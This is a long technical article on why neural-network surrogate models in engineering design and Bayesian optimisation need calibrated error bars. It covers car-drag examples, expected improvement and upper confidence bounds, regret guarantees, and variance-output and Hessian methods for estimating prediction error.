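# Why neural networks used in engineering design and Bayesian optimisation need reliable estimates of their own prediction error

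## Surrogate models and the error of a single prediction

A surrogate model is a fast model that engineers train to imitate a slow computer simulation or physical test. Given a description of a design, it predicts within seconds the result that the simulation or test would have produced. Designers use surrogates to compare thousands of candidate shapes. Laboratories use them in Bayesian optimisation, a search that repeatedly fits a surrogate to the results so far and uses its predictions to choose the next experiment. Plant operators use similar models to predict what a healthy machine's sensors should read, and they treat a large gap between prediction and reading as a sign of a fault. Neural networks are increasingly used for these tasks, but an ordinary neural network doesn't indicate how wrong its prediction may be.

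### What a true evaluation costs

A car's drag coefficient measures how strongly the air resists its shape, after accounting for its size and speed. Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *DrivAerStar*, worked with three versions of a standard research car: a fastback, whose roof slopes down to the tail, a notchback, which has a separate boot, and an estate. Their drag coefficients in the wind tunnel were 0.278, 0.279 and 0.299. Aerodynamicists call a difference of 0.001 a drag count, so the fastback and the notchback are one count apart, and the estate is 20 counts above the notchback.

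A true evaluation is one run of the simulation or test that the surrogate imitates. For drag, this is usually a program that divides the air around the car into millions of cells and solves the equations of fluid flow across them. The computing time depends mostly on how the program treats turbulence. Qiu and colleagues computed only the time-averaged flow and used 1.08 million core-hours for 12,000 cars, or about 90 hours of one processor core per car. Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues (2024), in *DrivAerML*, also simulated the larger eddies, which is more dependable where the flow breaks away from the body. A typical run took around 40 hours on 1,536 cores, or more than 60,000 core-hours per car.

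*CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) timed several trained networks at about 30 milliseconds to predict the pressure at 10,000 points on a car's surface. GM (2026) reported that one round of design and aerodynamic checking used to take about two weeks, and that a model trained on its own simulations now predicts the drag in less than a minute. According to the French AI company Mistral, a conventional full-vehicle crash simulation occupies hundreds or thousands of cores for hours, and for up to a day at the finest detail. Mistral has previewed a network that predicts frontal crashes in seconds. In materials research the true evaluation is often a physical experiment, which takes days to weeks and costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, according to Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*.

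Surrogates are generally built in the three steps that Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026) describe in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*: running the slow model on a manageable number of inputs, fitting an adjustable function to the results, and using that function in place of the slow model. For a car, the engineer first decides what may vary. Qiu and colleagues varied 20 shape parameters and spread their cars evenly over the allowed ranges. The engineer also leaves some cars out of the fitting and compares the surrogate's predictions for them with the simulated values. Papers usually report the average gap on these held-back cars as the surrogate's accuracy. A network that Qiu and colleagues trained on 1,200 cars missed the simulated drag by 2.78% on average, or about 8 counts.

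Error here means the difference between the surrogate's prediction and the true evaluation. The simulation also differs from wind tunnel measurements, by 1.04% on average for Qiu and colleagues, and no error estimate for the surrogate covers that difference.

### What a network and a Gaussian process return

For a design described by x, μ(x) is the predicted value and σ(x) is the predicted standard deviation of its error, which is roughly how large an error to expect for that design. An error bar is σ(x) itself or an interval built from it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value lies within 1.96 σ(x) of μ(x) about 95% of the time.

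A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights. The car networks in *CarBench* have between 1.4 and 33 million of them. Fitting starts from random weights. The training program computes predictions for some of the N training cars, measures the average squared miss,

(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − μ(xᵢ))²,

where yᵢ is the simulated drag of car i, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes this quantity smaller. It repeats this many thousands of times. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the network returns a μ(x) for any x at all, including designs unlike anything in the data. Nothing in the procedure produces a σ(x).

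A Gaussian process, the statistical model that engineers used for this job before networks, works from similarity. The engineer chooses a formula, the kernel, that converts the distance between two designs into a correlation: 1 for identical cars, near 0 for very different ones. The prediction for a new car is then a weighted mixture of the drags already simulated. The arithmetic is simplest with only one simulated car, whose drag came out as y. If the new car has correlation ρ with it, then

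μ(x) = m + ρ (y − m) and σ(x) = s √(1 − ρ²),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation that the engineer would assign to any car's drag before the first run. Suppose m is 0.280, s is 10 counts and y is 0.290. For a near twin with ρ = 0.9 the model returns 0.289 with σ(x) = 4.4 counts. For a very different car with ρ = 0.1 it returns 0.281 with σ(x) = 9.95 counts, hardly less than the 10 it began with. With many simulated cars the calculation uses the table of all their correlations, but it behaves in the same way: σ(x) is small near the data and grows back towards s away from it.

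A formula therefore gives the error bar along with the prediction, but the error bar depends on the kernel. Once the engineer has fitted the kernel settings to the simulated drags, σ(x) depends only on where the simulated cars lie. If drag jumps at some roof angle where the kernel assumes a gentle slope, the error bar near the jump will be too small.

Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, date the use of Gaussian processes as stand-ins for expensive simulations to the early 2000s. The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of training cases. Westermann and Evins (2021), in *Using Bayesian deep learning approaches for uncertainty-aware building energy surrogate models*, put the practical limit of standard Gaussian processes at a few thousand cases. A set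 of 12,000 cars, each with a surface of some four million triangles, therefore calls for a neural network.

### Noise and model uncertainty

Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation between repeated tests of the same input. Two wind tunnel readings of the same car will differ a little, and collecting more data does not remove that variation. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is error that comes from a lack of data or an imperfect model, and more data can reduce it.

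A surrogate needs an error bar even when it is fitted to a deterministic simulation. Simulating the same car with the same settings gives the same drag every time, so the data contain no noise, and Westermann and Evins treat their building simulations as noise-free. But the engineer has simulated only a finite number of designs, and the surrogate's predictions for the designs between them can still be wrong.

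Even close to the data some error stays. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a study from NVIDIA of car, aerofoil and crash simulations, split the predicted variance of one of their models into two terms:

σ²(x) = σ²_epi(x) + σ²_res(x).

The term σ²_epi is the kind of uncertainty that a Gaussian process estimates, and it can shrink as relevant data accumulate. The residual term σ²_res is a learned estimate of the error that remains because the network does not reproduce every feature of the simulated flow. In a noisy experiment, σ²_res would include the noise, but these simulations are deterministic, so Tangsali and colleagues interpret it as model discrepancy. An engineer who drops this term because simulations have no noise will get error bars that are too small.

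Some simulations are also not entirely free of noise. The forces in Ashton and colleagues' runs fluctuate with the eddies, so each drag value is an average over time, and they stopped a run once the statistical error of that average fell to ±1.5 counts. Across 500 different cars, this remaining error probably follows no pattern that a surrogate could learn, so in practice it would act as noise.

### Equal averages, unequal errors

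Suppose two surrogates predict the drag of the same ten cars, and each misses by 8 counts on average. Surrogate A misses by 8 counts on every car. Surrogate B misses by 3 counts on nine of them and by 53 on the tenth. B is more accurate on nine of the cars, but its prediction for the tenth is useless to anyone about to build that car. An engineer can't tell from the average error that B has one very bad prediction, or which car it is for.

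Something close to this happened when Tangsali and colleagues trained their networks only on fastbacks and then tested them on 100 unseen cars of each body style. The table gives the average drag error of a plain network and of one with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and averages the predictions from several passes.

| Test cars | Plain network | Network with dropout |
|---|---|---|
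| Fastbacks | 4.4% | 6.0% |
| Notchbacks | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Estates | 9.7% | 6.3% |
| All 300 cars | 6.0% | 5.9% |

The two networks perform equally well over all the cars. A team that tested only on fastbacks, the kind of car it had trained on, would choose the plain network, and its predictions would then be off by an average of 29 counts on estates with a coefficient around 0.30. Tangsali and colleagues trained the two networks separately and caution against crediting such differences to the added technique alone. These figures are averages over 100 cars, so the errors on single cars must vary at least as widely.

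The uncertainty reported in a benchmark may not describe the error of a single prediction. Elrefaie and colleagues give the error of their most accurate network as 0.1358 ± 0.0024, where 0 would be a perfect map of the surface pressure. The ± describes how far the average would move with a different sample of test cars, and they distinguish it from uncertainty about an individual prediction. It is of little use for an individual car, since the second-best network was more accurate than the best on about one test car in nine. When they withheld a whole body style from training, one network's error ranged from 0.17 on unseen notchbacks to 0.49 on unseen fastbacks. The training set was also much smaller in the fastback case, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the body style and how much from the amount of training data.

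For building design, Westermann and Evins similarly warn that average test errors "can be deceiving", because test cases are usually spread evenly across the whole range of possible designs, while an architect cares about one part of it.

### The argument for error bars

The case for giving these networks error bars has five premises.

1. Planners, designers and monitors act on single predictions: the next experiment, the chosen shape, the reading that sets off an alarm.
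2. A model's average accuracy does not give the error of the prediction that someone acts on.
3. The right action depends on that error.
4. Engineers can make networks estimate it.
5. The estimate holds at the inputs on which people act.

If all five are true, reliable error bars widen the range of decisions that an engineer can leave to a model. The engineer can act on the predictions with small error bars and send the rest to the simulator, instead of treating every prediction as if it might be the bad one. Westermann and Evins tried this with their building model. Sending the 10% of designs with the largest predicted uncertainty to the simulator cut the error by up to 30%, whereas sending a random 10% would have cut it by about 10% at most.

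The premise that people act on single predictions mostly holds, with one exception. Ranftl and colleagues discuss surrogates that engineers run thousands or millions of times to find how uncertainty in material properties leads to a range of stresses. No single prediction matters much there, and average accuracy is closer to what the user needs. The premise about averages is arithmetic, and the ten cars above are enough to show it.

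When a design has to meet a threshold, it is easy to tell whether the right action depends on the error. Say a car's drag coefficient must be below 0.280 and the surrogate predicts 0.275. If σ(x) is 2 counts, the chance of missing the target is under 1%, and going ahead is reasonable. If σ(x) is 10 counts, the chance is about 31%, and it is worth running a simulation first. Nemani and colleagues give the example of a bearing predicted to last another 120 ± 15 weeks, which would need a different maintenance plan if the prediction were 120 ± 100 weeks.

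The dispute over this premise concerns searches, where the aim is only to find a good design. A surrogate that overestimates every candidate by 10 counts still ranks the best one first. IBM Research describes a test in which the race-car maker Dallara compared several rear diffusers, the part under the body that increases downforce, using both conventional simulation and a surrogate. Both methods led to the same choice, the simulation in several hours and the surrogate in about 10 seconds, and the choice needed no error bar. Nemani and colleagues also report that engineers have long used the error bars of Gaussian processes to guide searches while making little effort to check them. Those error bars may have been good enough unchecked, or searches may tolerate poor ones, so the need for reliable error bars in a search has to be shown by experiment.

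There is little doubt now that engineers can make a network estimate its own error, at least for familiar inputs. Tangsali and colleagues used three methods on the same car data. After they rescaled the error bars using held-back fastbacks, the intervals contained the true values for new fastbacks at close to the intended rate. It is still unclear which method to use and how much computing to use for it.

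The most doubtful of the five premises is that the error estimate holds for the inputs people act on. People use a surrogate for designs that nobody has simulated, and a search for lower drag tends to lead away from ordinary cars. Tangsali and colleagues warn that an unfamiliar input does not necessarily produce a large σ(x), and they explain how this can happen in the model that ends in a Gaussian process. The network first converts each point on the car's surface into a list of internal features, and the Gaussian process measures similarity between those features. If the features of an unusual estate happen to fall among those of the fastbacks in the training data, the similarity is high and σ(x) is small, however bad the drag prediction is. In their test the predicted uncertainty did rise, most of all on the estates, but the method does not guarantee that it will do so for the next unfamiliar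 shape.

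## How error bars choose the next experiment

A laboratory looking for the strongest adhesive can make and test only a small share of the possible recipes. After each result, the recipe with the highest predicted strength is often a bad choice for the next test. Bayesian optimisation chooses using both the predicted strength, μ(x), and the estimated error of that prediction, σ(x), so a wrong σ(x) can change which recipe the laboratory tests.

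### The loop

Let f(x) be the true result for design x, known only after a true evaluation. The aim is to find the x with the largest f(x). To minimise drag, an engineer can maximise its negative. The loop below follows the pseudocode in *Diagnosing and fixing common problems in Bayesian optimization for molecule design* (Tripp and Hernández-Lobato, 2024).

1. Evaluate a few starting designs.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the results so far.
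3. Score the candidates with an acquisition function, a formula that uses μ(x) and σ(x), and pick the candidate with the highest score.
4. Run the true evaluation for that candidate.
5. Add the result to the data and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

Step 3 takes little compute because it needs only the surrogate, but it still rarely covers every candidate. Chemists estimate there are 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, of which a project can test perhaps 100 to 10,000. In Tripp and Hernández-Lobato's runs, a program that mutates and combines known molecules proposed about 1,000 candidates for each one evaluated. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, but any model that returns both a prediction and its uncertainty will do, including a neural network with added error bars.

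The two simplest scores work badly. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, describe picking the highest predicted mean μ(x) as "too greedy too soon". The search settles on the first decent peak and keeps testing around it. Picking the highest predicted uncertainty σ(x) improves the surrogate across the whole space, including the parts that are plainly poor. For a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, this rule would pick the same designs whatever the results were.

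### Expected improvement

Expected improvement, the most common acquisition function, combines the surrogate's prediction with its error bar. Let f⁺ be the best result so far. A new design x improves on it by f(x) − f⁺ if that is positive, and by zero otherwise. Expected improvement is the average of this gain over the surrogate's predicted distribution for f(x).

If f(x) follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals μ + σu, where u is a standard normal variable. The design beats f⁺ when u is larger than −z, where

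z = (μ − f⁺)/σ

is the distance from the best result to the prediction, measured in error bars. Averaging the gain over those values of u gives

EI = ∫ (μ − f⁺ + σu) φ(u) du, from u = −z upwards,
EI = (μ − f⁺) Φ(z) + σ φ(z).

Here φ is the standard normal bell curve and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. The constant μ − f⁺ is multiplied by the probability that u exceeds −z, which is Φ(z). The other term contains the integral of u φ(u) from −z upwards, which equals φ(z) because u φ(u) is the derivative of −φ(u).

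The first term is the predicted gain multiplied by the probability of any gain. It is negative when the surrogate predicts a result below f⁺. The second term comes from the spread and is always positive. A wider spread always raises the score because results above f⁺ count in full, while results below it count as zero, since the laboratory still has its old best recipe. The first term rewards exploitation (testing where the surrogate predicts good results), and the second rewards exploration (testing where the prediction may be far off).

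Suppose the best adhesive so far has strength 10. Candidate A is a small variation on it, with μ = 10.5 and σ = 0.2. Candidate B is an unfamiliar recipe, with μ = 9.5 and σ = 2. The last row shows B again with σ a third of what it should be.

| Candidate | μ | σ | Chance of beating 10 | Average gain if it does | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.5 | 0.2 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 9.5 | 2 | 40% | 1.43 | 0.57 |
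| B, σ too small | 9.5 | 0.67 | 23% | 0.39 | 0.09 |

With the correct error bars, the laboratory tests B, even though B will probably turn out worse than its current recipe. With the wrong error bar, it tests A instead. A rule based only on the chance of improvement would pick A in both cases, but Tripp and Hernández-Lobato say few people use that rule because it treats large and small gains alike.

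An error much smaller than threefold is enough to put B's score below A's. This happens once B's σ drops below about 1.81, an understatement of roughly 10%. A's score barely depends on its own σ, since nearly all of it comes from the predicted gain. Errors in σ matter most for candidates whose prediction lies near or below f⁺, as it usually does for unexplored designs.

The loss on this single choice is small, 0.07 of expected improvement, but it grows if the error persists. If A comes out at 10.5 as predicted, f⁺ becomes 10.5, and B's expected improvement is then 0.40 with σ = 2 but only 0.02 with σ = 0.67. The laboratory has learned nothing about the region around B and is now even less likely to run an experiment there.

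*Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (Bull, 2011) derives expected improvement as the best choice for someone who will stop after one more evaluation. This rule ignores how a result could inform later evaluations. Planning several steps ahead would be better in principle, but it takes a great deal of computation, and the one-step rule performs well in practice.

The formula also needs a value for f⁺, which is not obvious when the experiment is noisy, because the highest reading may have been a lucky one. In *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the search keeps closing in on the optimum when f⁺ is the surrogate's best predicted mean, but they could prove only a weaker result when f⁺ is the highest reading.

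### The upper confidence bound

The other common score is the upper confidence bound,

UCB = μ + βσ,

where β is a number that the user chooses. The score is an optimistic estimate of the result. With β = 2 and normal errors, the truth lies below it about 98% of the time. In the adhesive example A scores 10.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 10.9 and B scores 9.5 + 2 × 2 = 13.5, so the laboratory tests B. If the surrogate returns 0.67 for B's σ, B scores 10.84 and A wins, though narrowly.

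β sets how much the search explores. At β = 0 the rule picks the highest prediction, and at a very large β it picks the largest error bar. For these two candidates the switch comes at β = 0.56. Expected improvement has no such dial. It compares each candidate with f⁺, which the upper confidence bound ignores, and the balance between exploring and exploiting follows from the formula. In practice Tripp and Hernández-Lobato find that expected improvement leans towards exploitation.

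The upper confidence bound and expected improvement can perform very similarly. Srinivas and colleagues tested several rules on temperatures from 46 sensors in a building, using each rule to find the warmest spot with few readings. These two did not differ significantly from each other, and both clearly beat the other rules, including those that used the mean alone or the error bar alone. The kernel came from two thirds of the same sensors' data, so the error bars were probably better than those in most searches.

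### Error bars that are far too small or far too large

As the error bars shrink towards zero, both rules turn into picking the highest prediction, and the search stays near designs already tested. Tripp and Hernández-Lobato show this with a function of one variable. All the known points are near a modest peak on the left, and a higher peak on the right is unexplored. With a kernel that allows f to vary by about 0.1, the points on the left look nearly optimal and the model predicts no gain from exploring the right. With a kernel that allows variation of about 1.0, some points on the right have a fair chance of being better.

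A surrogate that assumes f changes too slowly can produce the same failure. A Gaussian process's length scale sets the distance over which it expects results to stay similar. If the length scale is too long, a few results at one end of the input range also shrink the error bars at the other end. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) gives the example of a function that is almost a straight line except for a bump containing the maximum. The early results come from the straight part, so the fitted length scale is long, the intervals miss the bump, and a confidence-bound search keeps evaluating a lower peak.

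This also happens on standard test problems. In *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (2024), a third of the searches on a common six-variable test function overestimated its smoothness and settled on a local minimum of −3.20, when the true minimum was −3.32. Many engineers would accept this loss of under 4%, but the method does not guarantee that the loss will be as small on other functions.

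Tripp and Hernández-Lobato suspected the same fault in an earlier test of Bayesian optimisation on 23 molecule-design tasks, where it had done worse than other methods. The program had fitted its kernel to the starting molecules, most of which scored poorly, and this probably made the error bars too small. They widened the error bars, described the molecules in more detail, and searched more candidates at each step. The total score rose by more than 3 points to 16.3, compared with 14.2 for the best method in the original comparison. Because they made all three changes together, it's unclear how much of the gain came from the wider error bars.

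Error bars that are far too large cause the opposite failure. If both σ values in the adhesive example were ten times larger, the upper confidence bounds with β = 2 would be 14.5 for A and 49.5 for B, and the one-point difference between the predictions would hardly matter. The search then goes wherever σ is largest, which means far from earlier evaluations. It spreads over the whole space with little regard to the results and does little better than picking designs at random.

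This comes more from the differences between the σ values than from their size. If every candidate has the same σ, both rules rank the candidates by μ alone, however large or small σ is. An engineer who uses a network's average test error as the error bar for every design is therefore still doing the greedy search.

### One wrong factor, or a different error for each candidate

For the upper confidence bound, multiplying every σ by a constant c has the same effect as changing β, since

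μ + β(cσ) = μ + (βc)σ.

If all the error bars are a third of their proper size, tripling β gives the same choices as correct error bars would. A user who tunes β by trial and error makes this correction without knowing it. Expected improvement has no β to tune. With both σ values at a third of their proper size, A still scores 0.50 but B drops to 0.09, so the choice switches from B to A. Multiplying every σ by a single factor estimated from held-back data corrects this.

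Errors in σ that differ between candidates are worse. Suppose a third adhesive, C, has μ = 9 and σ = 1.5. With correct error bars and β = 2, the scores are 10.9 for A, 13.5 for B and 12 for C, so B wins. If only B's σ is wrong, at 0.67, B beats A only when β is above 2.13 and beats C only when β is below 0.60, so no value of β leads the laboratory to test B.

Gaussian processes make errors of this second kind too. Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023) point out in *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* that the usual way of fitting the kernel, which picks the settings that make the observed data most probable, tends to give good predictions but seldom calibrated error bars. In their illustration, the 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the data but were needlessly wide far from the data. Multiplying every interval by a larger constant would raise the coverage but also widen the intervals that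 were already too wide.

Networks can make the same kind of error, because they do not always give unfamiliar shapes a large σ. Later sections cover whether correcting such errors improves a search in practice.

### What the theory guarantees

Regret is the gap between the best possible result and the result that the search found. Most of the theory concerns cumulative regret, the sum of the gaps over all T evaluations:

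R_T = Σ (f(x*) − f(x_t)),

where x* is the best design and x_t is the design evaluated at step t. If the average gap R_T/T goes to zero, the search must come arbitrarily close to the best result, since the best of T evaluations is at least as good as their average.

Srinivas and colleagues proved such a result for the upper confidence bound, and the central step is short. Suppose that for every candidate and at every step the truth lies within β error bars of the prediction, so that |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x). The search picked x_t because it had the highest score, so its score is at least that of x*, which in turn is at least f(x*):

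μ(x_t) + βσ(x_t) ≥ μ(x*) + βσ(x*) ≥ f(x*).

The true result at x_t is no lower than μ(x_t) − βσ(x_t). Subtracting this from the line above gives

f(x*) − f(x_t) ≤ 2βσ(x_t).

An evaluation can only be bad, then, if the error bar there was large, and in that case the evaluation shrinks the error bars around it. A search can't keep making large mistakes, because it runs out of places with large error bars. Adding up the steps, Srinivas and colleagues obtain

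R_T ≤ β_T √(C T γ_T),

where β_T is the value of β at step T, C depends only on the noise, and γ_T is the most that any T evaluations could reveal about f. For smooth kernels γ_T grows very slowly. Apart from logarithmic factors the average gap then shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many evaluations.

The argument works only if the intervals contain the true values of f. Srinivas and colleagues prove that they do under either of two assumptions: either f is a random draw from the same Gaussian process that the search uses, with the same kernel and noise, or f is any function whose complexity, as measured by the kernel, stays below a known limit. An engineer cannot check either assumption from a few dozen results.

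The intervals must also hold for all candidates and all steps at once, a much stricter requirement than ordinary calibration, which lets 90% intervals miss 10% of the time. In one experiment with 1,000 candidates and a 90% guarantee, the formula for β gives 4.4 at the first evaluation and 6.9 at the thousandth. The search did better with these values cut to about 2.0 and 3.1, so the proof required wider intervals than the search needed in this case.

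Bull shows that, for noise-free evaluations of a function with d inputs and smoothness ν, no method can guarantee that the gap between the best value found and the true optimum shrinks faster than n^(−ν/d) after n evaluations. Evenly spaced designs achieve this rate while ignoring every result, so a method doesn't need error bars to match it. With 20 inputs and ν = 1, halving the guaranteed gap takes about a million times as many evaluations. Bull nevertheless calls the evenly spaced method clearly poor on average, because it never uses what it learns. The practical case for error bars therefore depends on how searches behave on typical problems, which has to be tested by experiment.

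### When expected improvement never finds the best design

Bull also proved that expected improvement can permanently fail to approach the optimum. If the kernel settings stay fixed, the search converges on the optimum of every function in the class that the kernel describes. But engineers usually re-estimate the settings from the data after each evaluation. For standard kernels of limited smoothness, Bull constructed smooth functions on which the search with re-estimated settings, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, never gets within some fixed distance of the optimum.

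The cause is an error bar that shrinks everywhere at once. The estimated scale of variation, s, comes from

s² = R²/n,

where R² measures the variation in the results so far and n is their number. Bull shows that R² can never pass a ceiling that depends on f. If the new results hold no surprises, R² hardly grows, while n goes up by one each time. After 100 evaluations s is at most a tenth of that ceiling's square root. Every σ(x) is proportional to s, so the error bars shrink even in regions that nobody has tested.

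Expected improvement is very sensitive to the size of the error bars. If candidate B's σ falls from 2 to 0.2, its score falls from 0.57 to 0.0004, and the search stays with the small gains near its best design. Here all the error bars are wrong by the same factor, which a larger β would offset in a confidence-bound search.

The functions in Bull's proof are ordinary. The one Bull plots is smooth with flat stretches, and Bull calls it a reasonable function to optimise. But a Gaussian process gives flat stretches zero probability, so the formula for s is inaccurate for them. An engineer may never meet such a function, but when a search settles down, they can't tell from the error bars whether it has found the optimum or stopped exploring too early.

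Researchers have found several repairs:

- Bull removes the division by n, so that s no longer shrinks just because the search has run for longer. This restores convergence.
- Bull also proves convergence for a search that evaluates a random design at a small fraction of steps. The cost is a few wasted evaluations.
- Vazquez and Bect (2007), in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm*, keep their guarantee if the engineer estimates the settings from a first batch of evaluations and then leaves them alone.
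- Berkenkamp and colleagues slowly shorten the length scales as a confidence-bound search goes on. This widens the error bars until the intervals hold the true function, after which the usual argument applies. The search explores more than it would with the correct settings, and that extra regret is the price of not knowing them.

Guarantees of this last kind, for searches that start without the right settings, are rare. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) found only one method to compare with its own, that of Berkenkamp and colleagues, for cases where only an upper limit on the length scale is known. By contrast, according to *Nonparametric Bayesian Optimization for General Rewards* (2026), a Gaussian-process search can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of evaluations, so that the average gap never closes, when the noise produces occasional extreme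 values or when f varies faster in some regions than in others. The same paper proposes a more flexible surrogate that closes the gap.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues proved the first guarantee on cumulative regret for the original form of expected improvement with noisy results. They showed that the regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4) for a smooth kernel, when f is a draw from the Gaussian process in use. At that rate, halving the average gap takes about sixteen times as many evaluations, but the regret may well grow more slowly than this bound.

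### Guarantees for networks

All these proofs rely on the formula for a Gaussian process's σ(x), which networks lack. Earlier theory for networks mostly replaced the network with a simplified version, either linear in its weights or infinitely wide. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (Oliveira, 2026) covers ordinary finite networks with smooth activation functions.

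The method in that paper is a form of Thompson sampling, in which the search draws one random guess at the whole function and evaluates the design that is best under that guess. Before each evaluation, the program starts a new network from random weights and trains it on the results so far, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. It then picks the design with the highest prediction. The trained network fits the data where there are any and stays close to its random start elsewhere, so different starts lead the search to different designs. The program therefore explores without computing a σ(x).

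Oliveira proves that the network's error at every candidate is at most a multiple of the σ(x) that a suitable Gaussian process would return for the same data, so the cumulative regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The σ(x) appears only in the proof. The theorem supports a search that explores through random restarts, but not error bars that a network might return itself.

The bound also requires a finite list of candidates with a single best one, and some setting of the network's weights must reproduce the true function exactly. Its logarithmic factor is log T raised to an exponent that grows with an effective dimension, which may be as large as the number of weights. For a network with 1,000 weights, the exponent could exceed 250, which would make the bound useless for any realistic number of evaluations. The bound is useful only if the effective dimension is far smaller,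 and the paper does not establish how small it is.

Oliveira's small demonstration used 41 candidates, 300 noisy evaluations and a small neural network as the true function. Most of the ten runs returned to the best candidate repeatedly, but some tested it rarely or never. Three hundred evaluations would have been enough to test every candidate seven times.

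## Why an ordinarily trained network gives no error bar

Acquisition functions that use error bars need an error estimate σ(x) for each candidate, but a network trained in the usual way returns only a prediction μ(x). In the early 1990s, researchers proposed estimating σ(x) with a second network output for the variance or with a formula based on the curvature of the loss, but each method gives only part of σ(x).

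### What squared error leaves out

Suppose three tests of the same adhesive give strengths of 10, 12 and 14. The single prediction with the smallest average squared error is their mean, 12. It would also be 12 if the tests had given 11.9, 12 and 12.1. Lowe and Zapart (1998), in *Point-wise Confidence Interval Estimation by Neural Networks*, state the general rule that a network that minimises squared error approximates the average result for each input. Its output therefore does not show how widely results vary around that average.

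Even when a simulation is deterministic and its results have no random spread, an ordinarily trained network doesn't record which designs the engineer has simulated. A network with a million weights can fit a thousand simulated cars with a vast number of different weight settings. These settings agree on the thousand cars and differ elsewhere, so their disagreement about a new car would be some guide to the error there. Training produces only one of these settings. Unlike a Gaussian process, a network doesn't keep its training cars, so no step of its calculation measures how far a new car is from them.

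### Why the training error is no substitute

The typical error on the training data is too small to use as the error bar for new inputs, because training adjusted the weights to reduce exactly those errors. In *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994), Nix and Weigend trained a network to predict the next reading of a laser's intensity. Its mean squared error was about 12 times larger on some 24,000 further readings than on the training cases, so its typical error was about 3.5 times larger. This happened even though the network had only 12 hidden units feeding its prediction and Nix and Weigend had stopped training early to limit overfitting.

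In larger networks, the training error can be no guide at to how accurate predictions will be. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) consider networks with enough weights to fit every training point exactly, even when the data are noisy. The training error is then zero, however inaccurate the predictions on new inputs are. Data held back from training give a fair estimate of the average error, but this is still one number for all inputs.

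### A second output for the variance

Nix and Weigend's repair was to add an output. The network returns both μ(x) and σ²(x), and training minimises

L = ½ Σ [log σ²(xᵢ) + (yᵢ − μ(xᵢ))²/σ²(xᵢ)].

This is the Gaussian likelihood loss. Apart from a constant, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data if the errors follow a normal distribution. The first term penalises a large σ, and the second penalises misses that are large compared with σ. If the network's prediction for a car is off by 8 counts, the expression in brackets is 6.77 for σ = 4, 5.16 for σ = 8 and 5.80 for σ = 16, so the loss is lowest when σ matches the miss. Over many similar inputs, the best σ² is the average squared miss.

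The method works well with plenty of data. Nix and Weigend generated 1,000 points with noise that varied along the input, and tested the network on 100,000 more. The true value lay within one σ for 67.0% of them and within two for 94.6%, compared with the 68.3% and 95.4% expected for exactly normal errors. On the laser readings, the share within two σ fell from 94.9% on the training cases to 88.0% on new ones.

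The method fails when a network fits its training data almost exactly. As the errors shrink to zero, training can always lower the loss further by shrinking σ² too. Jordahn and colleagues show that the push towards a smaller σ² grows like 1/σ², so the collapse speeds up as σ² falls. In their experiments, the predicted variances ended near zero unless they were rescaled using held-back data. Nix and Weigend had earlier guarded against this by fitting the prediction on one half of the data and the variance on the other.

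The loss can also make the prediction itself worse. Each training case pulls on μ(x) with a strength equal to its error divided by σ², so a car with an error of 10 counts and σ = 10 pulls a tenth as hard as one with an error of 1 count and σ = 1. Inputs that the network fits badly early in training, and so gives a large σ, may therefore stay badly fitted. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) analyses this problem. Jordahn and colleagues mostly did not see it when they trained until the predictions stopped improving, so longer training may be enough to avoid it.

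Neither holding back data nor training for longer makes the second output reflect a lack of training data. The loss L is a sum over training cases, so where there are none, no term depends on σ(x), and the network returns whatever its weights happen to produce. Lowe and Zapart tested this on a sine curve with noise in the middle and few points at one end. The second output was large in the noisy part and small at the sparse end, where the data had no noise but the fit was least reliable.

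Lowe and Zapart then used the method on a car engine, to replace the table that sets the ignition timing from load and speed. On a drive through a town, the predictions agreed well with the engine's actual timing, allowing for the error bars, except at idle, when the engine switches to a separate table. The training data contained no idling data. They still preferred this method to the two alternatives they tried, because it needed the least computation to run and its error bars were wide where the timing and fuel tables change quickly.

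For a deterministic simulation, the second output can learn the residual term of the variance, but the model uncertainty has to be estimated another way.

### Error bars from the curvature of the loss

The older repair does address model uncertainty. In 1990, Denker and LeCun, in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, computed the range of outputs consistent with a network's training data. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, developed the idea into a general method for error bars on both weights and outputs. Its formula is

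σ²(x) ≈ gᵀH⁻¹g.

Here g lists how much the output for x changes when each weight changes slightly. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the trained weights, where the loss is the sum of squared errors over the data divided by twice the noise variance. The data determine the weights precisely in directions where the loss rises steeply, and only loosely where it stays almost level. H⁻¹ gives the variance of the weights, and gᵀH⁻¹g gives the resulting variance of the prediction, with noise as a separate term.

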